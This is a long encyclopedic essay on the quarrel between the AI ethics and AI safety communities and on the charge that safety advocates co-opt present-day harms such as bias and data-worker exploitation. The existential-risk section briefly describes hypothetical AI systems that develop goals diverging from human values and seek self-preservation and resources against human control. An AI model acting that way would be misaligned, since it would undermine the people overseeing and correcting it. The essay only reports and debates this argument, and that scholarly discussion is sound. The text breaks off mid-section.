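# The charge that AI safety advocates co-opt present-day harms

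## Two research communities and how their quarrel began

Two groups of researchers and advocates study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about which dangers matter most. The AI ethics community focuses mainly on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, exploitation, surveillance and misinformation, while the AI safety community focuses mainly on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Some AI ethics scholars accuse safety advocates (members of the safety community who argue in public or lobby) of co-opting present-day harms by invoking them to gain credibility and then giving them little priority.

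Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms. He said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) considers the remark exaggerated but truer than one might wish. Häggström is a mathematician who teaches AI ethics, though his own sympathies lie with the safety side.

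### What each community studies

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. The field's best-known gathering is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT), first held in February 2018. People in this tradition tend to blame bad AI systems on the social prejudices and inequalities that those systems reproduce.

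AI safety grew out of control problems that theorists described in the mid-twentieth century. Its institutions include an early research group called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a website called the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss technical work. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists what the field does: theoretical work on whether advanced systems would share human interests, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does.

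The two communities also differ in moral outlook. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in safety research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They find that ethics research is committed to attending first to the people who carry the heaviest burdens. So a harm that falls on a small minority can rank high for the ethics community and low for the safety community, even when both agree on the facts.

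Both communities take money from the industry they criticize. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that many leading AI ethics researchers work at large technology companies because the money is there. Safety researchers work inside AI companies too, as Aaronson did. They also have philanthropic backers. Politico reported in 2023 on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington that received money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Ethics researchers complain that the safety side has far more resources, though Bristow and colleagues note that some on the safety side dispute that.

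### Harm, safety and alignment

The two communities use the same words differently. In AI ethics, "harm" includes stereotyping, job loss, exposure of private information and false arrest, and writers usually ask who in particular bears it. Safety researchers do not deny that these are harms, but they set priorities mostly by scale and permanence, which leads them to focus on risks such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, autonomous warfare and AI systems that escape control.

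"Safety" is the most contested of the three words. An influential technical agenda from 2016 defined the field by unintended and harmful behavior in real-world AI systems, which would include a biased hiring tool. Later definitions were narrower. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote one from 2021 that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", meaning roughly catastrophic ones, and one from 2024 that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power. They conclude that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked but apply the narrow one in practice. They want to restore the broad definition because the field's boundary affects what funders pay for and whom governments consult as experts. They acknowledge that even the broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics, since some of that work aims not to prevent harm but to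 address justice for people AI has already harmed, or the legitimacy of the power behind a system.

"Alignment" loosely means the degree to which an AI system does what we want. Safety researchers usually have the goals of a very capable system in mind. Bristow and colleagues record two objections to the word. It sounds euphemistic when the "misalignment" is a biased decision about somebody's credit score or criminal record, and it hides the question of whose wants should count when people want different things.

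### Existential risk and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Häggström outlines three main steps in the argument that AI poses such a risk. First, people can build a machine far superior to humans in the cognitive skills needed to take over the world. Second, they can do it in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless they make sure that its goals match human values, the machine may develop different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Two theses support the third step. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a capable machine would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any final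 goal. Häggström grants that this framework lacks the certainty of a theorem, but thinks it is well enough supported that ignoring it would be foolish. Many in AI ethics think the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible for the foreseeable future. Some of them also use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular community.

Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents typically hold that a person living centuries from now matters as much as a person alive today. Since the future could contain vastly more people than the present, they rank preventing extinction among their highest priorities. The view has close ties to effective altruism, a movement and strand of moral philosophy about doing the most good with one's resources. Not all safety work depends on longtermism, though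 critics in AI ethics often treat it as the premise. Häggström observes that by 2024 many estimates of the time until AI reaches the critical level had fallen from decades to under ten years. Anyone who believes such an estimate has reason to worry about people already alive.

### Three present-day harms

AI ethics researchers documented most of the harms that critics say safety advocates co-opt. The standard example of a biased system comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products did not identify anyone, though people often call the paper a face-recognition study. Existing test sets were mostly lighter-skinned faces (79.6% in one, 86.2% in another), so a good average score could hide poor results for darker-skinned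 people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist assigned the final labels on a six-point scale of skin type.

The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. MIT News reported that two of the products failed 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest skin type, which is close to random guessing. These error rates on portraits don't measure how many people were harmed. Buolamwini and Gebru connected them to harm by noting that police use related software to find suspects and could accuse the wrong person.

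The second example is the exploitation of data workers, who label and screen the material from which AI systems learn. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after she left Google, investigates the AI industry's dependence on these workers, many of them in the Global South and, in Time's words, "poorly paid, precarious". Gebru says the industry's talk of sentient machines helps hide these workers.

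*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) illustrated the risk of AI-made misinformation with an experiment by McGuffie and Newhouse. They showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and that extremists could fill recruitment message boards with such text to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. This was a demonstration, not an actual campaign. Another case had an identifiable victim but resulted from a software error rather than propaganda. The Guardian reported in 2017 that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

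### The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's departure

In their paper, Bender and Gebru asked whether language models, systems trained to predict strings of text, had grown too big. They began with the models' environmental harm and financial cost. By one estimate, training a single model with an especially expensive method emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. They argued that the people likely to suffer most from a warming climate were the least likely to benefit from the models. They then criticized the training data, which was scraped from the internet in quantities that nobody could document and overrepresented the views of people who already had power. They also warned that enthusiasm for large models drew effort away from other research.

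The title comes from the paper's description of a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, which makes them easy to mislead, and no one is accountable for the text.

Fortune (2020) reported that Google, where Gebru co-led the ethical AI team, asked her to withdraw the paper before publication. According to Time, she refused a demand to remove her name from it. On December 2, 2020, she announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper had ignored too much relevant research and that its authors had given Google only a day to review it. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying. One of them, according to Data Center Dynamics, was to learn who had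 given feedback on the paper. Dean would not agree, and wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru says she had asked to discuss a last date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her account before she got back. "I was fired," she wrote in a tweet that NDTV (2020) reproduced. Google says she resigned, and much of the disagreement is about whether an ultimatum counts as a resignation. Dean's reasons for blocking the paper are easier to question. The draft had 128 references, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review reported two days after the announcement that more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a letter of protest.

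The paper appeared in March 2021 with four names on it, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The slides for a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2021), list Margaret Mitchell as a collaborator, along with three people who do not appear on the published paper at all.

The episode shapes how critics see what followed. Gebru and Bender had warned about large language models about twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute over the paper. In 2023 the press and governments listened to people who warned that the same technology might end humanity. Bristow and colleagues report the resulting grievance that researchers on algorithmic harms struggled for attention and funding, and that some suffered professionally at companies that now invest in the safety community's concerns or at least say they take them seriously.

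The quarrel is also intellectual. Anyone who thinks a language model only recombines words will see talk of machines taking over as hype for the product. Safety researchers reply that this view ignores what such models could become once developers build autonomous agents on top of them.

Gebru's departure is weak evidence about the safety community, though. Her dispute was with managers at an AI company, and safety researchers play no part in any of these accounts. The episode shows how Google treated an employee who wrote about present-day harms, not whether safety advocates care about those harms.

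Gebru later criticized the safety community directly. With Émile P. Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. They argue that these ideologies have links to eugenics and lead followers to tolerate inequality and poverty for the sake of a distant goal. Many safety researchers call this unfair. Bristow and colleagues point out that even the critics concede that nobody knows how widely AI developers and researchers hold these views.

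Each side also has its own account of who started the hostility. Häggström began his essay expecting to find equal blame, but came to think that the people telling the other side to be quiet were overwhelmingly in AI ethics. His contacts in AI safety almost never objected to the ethicists' work. Ethics researchers complain more of being dismissed than of being told to be quiet, and have heard people on the safety side call their concerns "pet issues" or a fight over status.

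### Why the two-camp picture misleads

Many people belong to both communities, and many others to neither. Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a "false binary" and describe each camp only as a stereotype. Stereotypically, ethics people care about social harms, blame society and think the excitement about AI is unjustified, while safety people care about extinction, want technical fixes and think the excitement is justified. Real opinions don't divide this neatly, since someone can expect very powerful AI soon and worry chiefly about the concentration of power in a few companies. Cybersecurity professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people who want AI to advance faster fit neither description.

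The camps also agree on more than their reputations suggest. Members of both tend to think that technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same regulations. Bristow and colleagues still see the probability of uncontrollable AI as a root disagreement that leads to quarrels over money, urgency and good faith. Their evidence for overlap consists of examples, and co-authorship records are a better guide to how often the two groups work together.

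### Timeline

- **February 2018:** Buolamwini and Gebru present *Gender Shades* at the first FAccT conference.
- **January 2019:** Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh publish a call to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI.
- **December 2020:** Gebru leaves Google.
- **March 2021:** Bender, Gebru and colleagues publish *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.
- **November 2022:** Aaronson says that the two communities despise each other; OpenAI releases ChatGPT weeks later.
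- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **June 2023:** The journal Nature runs an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.
- **September 2024:** Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas release the version of *Views on AI aren't binary* cited here.
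- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, is among several people who warn of extinction.
- **Autumn 2026:** The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself imposed.
- **October 15, 2026:** The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that companies issue such warnings to distract from near-term harms.

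## What the charge of co-option claims

The accusation that Alexander rejects is about companies, which supposedly warn of extinction so that nobody looks at what their products do now. The charge of co-option has a different target. It concerns advocates who do talk about bias, exploited workers or misinformation, and who allegedly do so because the subject helps them win an argument about something else. Whoever makes the charge has to show four things:

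1. Appeal: safety advocates invoke a present-day harm in support of their own case.
2. Gain: the appeal wins them credibility or support.
3. Low priority: they put little money, research or political effort into reducing that harm.
4. Cost: people who work on the harm, or who suffer it, lose something as a result.

Anyone can check, by reading speeches and budgets, whether advocates appeal to present-day harms while giving them low priority. It is harder to check whether advocates gain from these appeals and whether the appeals do harm, because both are claims about causes. To show a gain, a critic needs some reason to think that a senator or a newspaper took an advocate more seriously for having mentioned biased hiring software. To show harm, the critic has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the advocate had not mentioned it, which nobody can observe.

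Critics also seldom specify the loss that co-option causes. A researcher may lose credit for an idea, an organization may lose a grant, or a word may become so vague that a regulator who promises "safety" no longer promises anything about discrimination. Some would add that it is wrong in itself to use people's suffering as an argument without asking them. But if that wrong counts as a loss, every uninvited appeal meets the condition, which then no longer helps distinguish co-option. The definition works better if the loss has to be one that somebody could point to.

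Motive does not appear among the conditions. An advocate may mean every word about biased hiring software and still meet all four.

### Who makes the charge, and in what words

Few critics use the word "co-opt" for what safety advocates do with bias or labor exploitation. One of the clearest uses of the word concerns vocabulary. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West object to the "appropriation and co-option" of safety engineers' terms by AI companies and AI safety organizations. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry.

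Engineers who build nuclear plants and weapons work with risk thresholds, levels of danger above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project veteran who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He thought engineers should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have kept the engineers' terms but dropped the thresholds. These terms include "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, and "red-teaming", attacking one's own system to find its faults. In their view, the terms now reassure buyers, including the military, about systems that nobody has held to an accepted standard. The charge against safety advocates has the same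 structure, but concerns the co-option of present-day harms instead of a profession's terms.

Critics who do write about present-day harms use other words. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that the safety side has managed to "hijack" the conversation. In a statement from DAIR (2023) about that year's pause letter, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors said that they agreed with several of its recommendations and had proposed them two years earlier. One recommendation was to use watermarks and similar systems to help people tell real media from synthetic. But they said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms".

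On the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023), a critic of the British government's AI safety summit wrote that "safety" sounds unobjectionable after years in which faulty systems had deprived people of state benefits and mistranslations had led to refugees being denied asylum. But the critic said the summit's idea of safety had nothing to do with such cases and concerned a danger hundreds of years away. Many safety researchers would put that danger within a decade or two. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI conference papers treat race, Silva (2026) warns that naming anti-Blackness does not mean addressing it adequately.

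None of these writers sets out all four conditions. Crooked Timber's critic comes close to stating the condition about appeal and explicitly states the one about low priority. The DAIR statement covers low priority and hints at lost credit, and Silva explains why a mention alone proves little. The charge is therefore partly a reconstruction that combines several complaints into one argument. The combined argument may be stronger than anything the critics wrote, but it may also be a position that none of them holds.

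### Where the concept comes from

The sociological concept goes back to Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency that began building dams in the American South in the 1930s. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he defined "cooptation" (his spelling) as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability or existence. The TVA handed its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges and their local agents, who had close ties to better-off farmers, in return for local support for its electricity program. As a result, the TVA began to side with better-off farmers, even against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor ones. Selznick called this informal cooptation, because the TVA gave up real power without announcing it. In formal cooptation, an organization gives outsiders a public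 role and a share of the responsibility but keeps the power. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits the book with inspiring scholars to study organizations as places where interest groups struggle.

Selznick's outsiders end up inside the organization. The critics use the word more loosely, since they say ethics researchers mostly stay outside while safety advocates make use of their subject. In Selznick's work, it also matters who gets to make decisions afterward. A safety group that quotes victims of biased software but gives ethics researchers no say has shared no power. If it appoints one to an advisory board that never meets, that is formal cooptation. If it lets them control part of the budget, its own aims may start to shift, as the TVA's did.

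In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, warns of a danger closer to the one Selznick originally described. He urges people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist joining the broad banner of "AI safety", because he thinks they would risk helping to build a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves the industry's constant taking of data unchallenged.

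Sociologists who study social movements take a more relaxed view of borrowed causes. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) examines how movements connect their message with what potential supporters already believe. A frame here is a way of interpreting events, such as seeing a factory closure as an injustice rather than bad luck. A movement can seek out people who already share its frame, emphasize a value that potential supporters hold, or try to change how they see the world. It can also extend its frame by taking up issues that matter to potential supporters but are secondary to its own aims. For example, a disarmament group might add unemployment to its leaflets because the people it hopes to recruit are out of work.

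Frame extension therefore already involves an appeal, a hoped-for gain and a lower priority, and sociologists treat it as a normal way to recruit. Organizations aren't always free to choose it, either. *Institutional Constraints on Social Movement "Frame Extension"* (Cornfield and Fletcher, 1998) uses the legislative agenda of the American Federation of Labor from 1881 to 1955 to examine how an organization's surroundings can compel it to widen its message or keep it from doing so. Co-option differs from frame extension only in the harm it does to the other group, so the charge depends on the condition that is hardest to prove.

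Some people think the safety movement has extended its frame too little. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article, suggests that a technical community focused on existential risk sounded the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. Advocates who try to build such a coalition will have to talk about what ordinary voters already worry about, and so will deliberately meet the appeal condition.

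The audience matters, though. The unemployed recruits in the disarmament example join the group, so they can leave or vote out its leaders if the leaflets turn out to be empty. When an advocate mentions bias to impress a legislative committee, the people who suffer from bias aren't members of anything and can't hold the advocate to account in these ways.

The third idea is interest convergence. Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, used it to explain the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools. The law professor Herbert Wechsler had doubted that any neutral principle could justify the ruling, since the Court seemed to have put Black people's freedom to associate above white people's freedom not to. Bell replied that for a brief period the two groups' interests had not really conflicted, because segregation embarrassed the United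 States in its Cold War competition with the Soviet Union and held back the industrialization of the South. He thought later rulings reflected interests that were diverging again. Johnson, in *Trying to Save the White Man’s Soul*, sums up Bell's thesis as the claim that Black interests in racial equality are accommodated only when they converge with white interests.

Bell's argument makes timing relevant. In his account, the weaker party's gain in 1954 was real but depended on the needs of the stronger one. By analogy, what safety advocates say about bias while legislators want to hear about it is weak evidence that they prioritize it, and what they do once the subject becomes a political liability is better evidence.

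Johnson disputes Bell's assumption that white people have no self-interested reason to end racial subjugation, and holds that the interests converge permanently. A similar argument can be made about AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe a path in which human rights violations erode democracy, coordination fails, and society becomes unable to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they offer no data for either estimate. If they are right, safety advocates have a lasting reason of their own to work on present-day harms.

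### Distraction, hype and ordinary coalitions

The better-known distraction argument has different premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that a discourse with those effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the safety nonprofit behind the pause letter, and so has a stake in the question.

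Neither step depends on what anyone says about bias, so an advocate who never mentions bias can still distract people from it, though not co-opt it. To answer the distraction argument, safety advocates have to show that attention, money and regulation did not shift away from present-day harms, or that something else caused the shift. To answer the charge of co-option, they can show that they never used the harm to argue their own case, or that they worked on it seriously.

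Complaints about company hype may be true, and would be damaging if so, but they accuse companies of exploiting fear of the future rather than somebody else's cause. A company that says its product could end humanity is also saying that the product is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a business to worry about, because either the technology stays under control and profits are safe, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. *AI Safety* (2024) makes a similar point about technology bosses, whose enthusiasm for safety may be a sign that it gives them a veneer for business as usual. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

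In an ordinary coalition, two groups back each other's demands without caring about them equally. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for such a coalition between the two AI communities. It argues that the root cause of AI's harms, existential or not, is the power of the companies that build it. It notes that Google fired ethics researchers who criticized language models, that Microsoft dismissed an entire ethics team, and that half of OpenAI's safety team left over its lax approach. Partners in such a coalition know what they are agreeing to and get something in return. The bargain may still be unfair, since a weak partner may have no better offer, but giving low priority to an ally's issue is not by itself an offense.

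### Ignoring a harm and using it

Critics who complain of co-option think that safety advocates bring present-day harms into the conversation, whereas the complaint of distraction is that they crowd those harms out. The two complaints cannot both be right about the same sentence of a speech, because a speaker who mentions biased policing draws at least some attention to it.

A campaign can both use a present-day harm and contribute to its neglect. An advocate might open her testimony to a legislature with the story of a man police arrested after a face-recognition error, then ask only for limits on training very large models. The story could help pass a law that does nothing about wrongful arrests, and legislators may even feel that they have dealt with harmful AI and turn to other business. The mention of the arrest would then have taken the place of a remedy. This is the most serious form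 of the charge, and it requires evidence about what the legislators did afterward.

The DAIR statement shows how easily the two complaints are confused. If the letter literally addresses none of the ongoing harms, it cannot have exploited them, so the appeal condition fails. The statement makes better sense if "address" means offering a remedy, or if the letter borrowed research and policy proposals rather than the harms themselves. Both readings are plausible, but they lead to different accusations.

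Safety advocates can fairly object that critics accuse them of distracting from bias if they keep quiet about it and of exploiting it if they mention it. They can get out of this bind by doing serious work on bias or by saying openly that they consider it a lower priority.

Silva quotes two people who took the second way in 2023. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once humans are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, told Rolling Stone that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva takes these remarks to show that the field does not regard racial harm as catastrophic. They may show that, but they are also close to the opposite of co-option, because both men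 mentioned present-day harms only to rank them lower, and neither sought support by appearing to care more about them than he did.

### Four test cases

The pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors then objected to the letter. The citation drew on the paper's authority, and the letter may have gained from it. But scholars routinely cite each other without permission, often to support conclusions the cited author would reject. If the letter's writers misstated what the paper shows, that is misrepresentation, which is a simpler charge and easier to prove. For the charge of co-option to hold, the people behind the letter must also have done little about the harms the paper describes, and the paper's authors must have lost something. Losing press coverage or policy influence to the letter would count, but losing control over how others use their work would not, because that happens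 to anyone who publishes.

A coalition that wins both partners' demands is not co-option, because neither partner has lost anything. For example, a safety group and a civil rights group might jointly support a bill that requires developers to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons and to audit hiring software for discrimination. If the bill passes, both groups get what they asked for, even if each cares little about the other's clause.

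Bell's work gives a reason to look at the law again some years later. If the regulator enforces only the weapons clause, the civil rights group may find that it used its influence to pass a law that serves someone else's goals. The law may also have taken a form that suited the stronger partner. Bell suspected something similar about school integration, and suggested that by 1980 better schools, whether integrated or all Black, might serve Black children's interests better.

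A company that speaks only of extinction cannot co-opt present-day harms, because it doesn't appeal to them. The 2023 extinction statement, for example, is a single sentence that compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention bias, workers or misinformation. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Rolling Stone India. The article also asks how the risk would have changed if people had listened to Gebru, which is a complaint about whose warnings get heard. Gebru and others may well have lost attention to the signatories, but the signatories didn't get it by invoking the harms she studied.

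It is less clear whether using the word "safety" alone counts as an appeal. If a company uses the word and an official thinks of wrongful arrests, the company benefits from an association it never stated. Counting that as an appeal would make almost every use of the word an offense, so it seems better to require either an explicit mention of present-day harms or a speaker who knows the audience has misunderstood.

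Silva observes that the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that should trigger extra safeguards, converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. Among the exceptions, NVIDIA requires an AI ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Omitting discrimination from a framework is evidence that a company gives it low priority, and would be evidence of co-option if the company also used its concern about fairness to win support for its work on catastrophic risk.

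The hardest case is a campaign that cites bias and also funds work on it. Suppose that stories about biased software fill half of its leaflets and that research on bias gets 2% of its budget. That is a small share of the budget, and it looks worse beside the leaflets, which give donors and legislators reason to expect far more. If the campaign gave bias only one sentence in fifty, the same 2% would mislead nobody. It therefore seems fairer to compare the effort a campaign puts into bias with the prominence it gives the issue than with its total budget. This test doesn't require safety advocates to rank bias first.

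Even a token grant, however, complicates the claim that the campaign leaves recipients worse off. Two percent of a large budget may be more than they could raise elsewhere, in which case the campaign has left them better off. But recipients may also hesitate to criticize whoever pays them, and the larger the grant, the stronger their reason to keep quiet. A larger grant can therefore weaken the claim that safety advocates give present-day harms low priority, while strengthening the claim that their campaign hurts the people working on those harms.

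### The reverse charge

Safety advocates similarly complain that ethics advocates took over their words. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) reports what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for well over a decade, told Semafor's technology editor. Yudkowsky wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems grant loans fairly, since the two are different problems. He said that most people in the field of AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening every word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts".

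This complaint fits the four conditions fairly well, except that the thing co-opted is a word rather than a harm. "Safety" had money and official attention behind it by then. The mandate of the new US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, so researchers on many present-day harms could claim a place under it. If Yudkowsky is right about the scorn, the low priority is obvious. As for the cost, a participant in a White House advisory committee's discussion worried that "safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI", and that work on biological weapons would therefore get caught up in fights over content moderation.

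*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, says that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with wokeness and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Some people in the field began saying "AI security" instead. The author is unsure how well the tactic worked.

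The reverse charge is weaker on the question of who had first claim to the word "safety". Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams were the first to define the problem of safe algorithmic systems, that they defined it broadly, and that the British safety institute then tried to narrow it. The former research director's history is even more awkward for Yudkowsky. People worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, the director writes, to make their work look legitimate by associating it with work such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Later they popularized "existential safety" to fight the resulting dilution. On that account, safety advocates broadened the word themselves, for their own advantage, and objected when others took the broad meaning at face value.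 The engineers whom Khlaaf and Myers West defend could say that they were working on safety before either community.

Some people on the research side don't want the narrow meaning back either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favor the broad definition, think any boundary that excludes work on bias, privacy and misinformation is arbitrary. Albergotti disagrees on practical grounds, and asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, would prefer that people name the particular risk they mean. These are reasonable arguments for precise terms, but they do not show that anyone took a term from someone else.

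The complaint is weaker for "alignment". The former research director recalls that safety researchers adopted the word specifically for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. It later spread to the training of chatbots, where early targets included racial and gender bias. A researcher recently told the director that they "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Ethics advocates did little to cause this change in meaning, at least on purpose, and many of them dislike the word because they consider it a euphemism.

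The case of the phrase "existential risk" is better documented. In a speech at the US Embassy in London during the 2023 summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* interprets the remark as a challenge to the summit's focus that raises the question of whose safety is at stake. Harris applied a term that safety advocates had defined for humanity as a whole to one person, which makes the term less exact. But she did so openly, to disagree with the people who used it in the other sense, and probably few of them mistook her question for an endorsement of their priorities.

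## Whether safety advocates borrow credibility from present-day harms

The first two conditions of the charge are that safety advocates invoke present-day harms to support their own case, and that doing so wins them credibility or support. Two public statements from spring 2023 make good test cases. The pause letter raised subjects that the ethics community studies and cited research on them. The extinction statement left present-day harms out of its one sentence, but its organizers mentioned several in the material they sent out with it.

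### The text of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated March 22 and became public on March 28. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw the text when the Institute asked them to sign. The wording is therefore evidence of how the Institute chose to argue, but only weak evidence of what the 31,810 signatories believed.

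"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Before making that demand, it asked four questions: whether people should let AI fill the media with "propaganda and untruth", automate every job, create nonhuman minds that could one day replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilization. The first two questions concern subjects that the ethics community works on, and the last two come from the safety community.

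The letter appeals to present-day harms only mildly. Its question about automating every job concerns a future economy rather than people who have already lost work. Its question about propaganda is closer to the present, because people could already use these models to produce fakes. The letter doesn't mention biased decisions, surveillance or harm to the people who label data, although the ethics community has documented these problems in detail.

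The Institute also wanted developers and policymakers to set up seven things: new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks and similar ways to tell real media from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Only the tracking and the research money belong mainly to the safety community's agenda. Regulators could have used most of the others against products already on sale. A liability law might help someone arrested because of a software error, and auditors could examine hiring software as well as GPT-5. So the Institute did ask for remedies, though it put them after the pause, which made the news.

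In the DAIR statement, Gebru, Bender and their coauthors wrote that the recommendations they agreed with were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They said the letter failed to address three ongoing harms: worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This goes too far on synthetic media, since they had just endorsed the letter's request for watermarks. They also agreed with the letter's position that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions. Their complaint is fully accurate only about exploited workers and stolen data, which the letter doesn't mention.

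They had a better objection to how the letter treated the harms it did mention. A sentence about machines that flood the internet with propaganda leaves out the companies that built and released the machines, and a request for institutions to help society cope assumes the disruption will happen. They wanted the law to hold the builders accountable and the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering the systems' output. An advocate can raise a harm and still leave out the part of the analysis that the people who study it consider most important.

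### What a citation implies

The letter opens by citing "extensive research" for its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be gravely dangerous to society and humanity. A note lists twelve works in alphabetical order, which is why *Stochastic Parrots* comes first. Judging by their titles, four are about current or near-term systems: *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, one on their effect on the labor market, and one on near-term AI as a factor in existential risk. Most of the rest are about alignment or the loss of control, and one is a book by Tegmark, the Institute's president.

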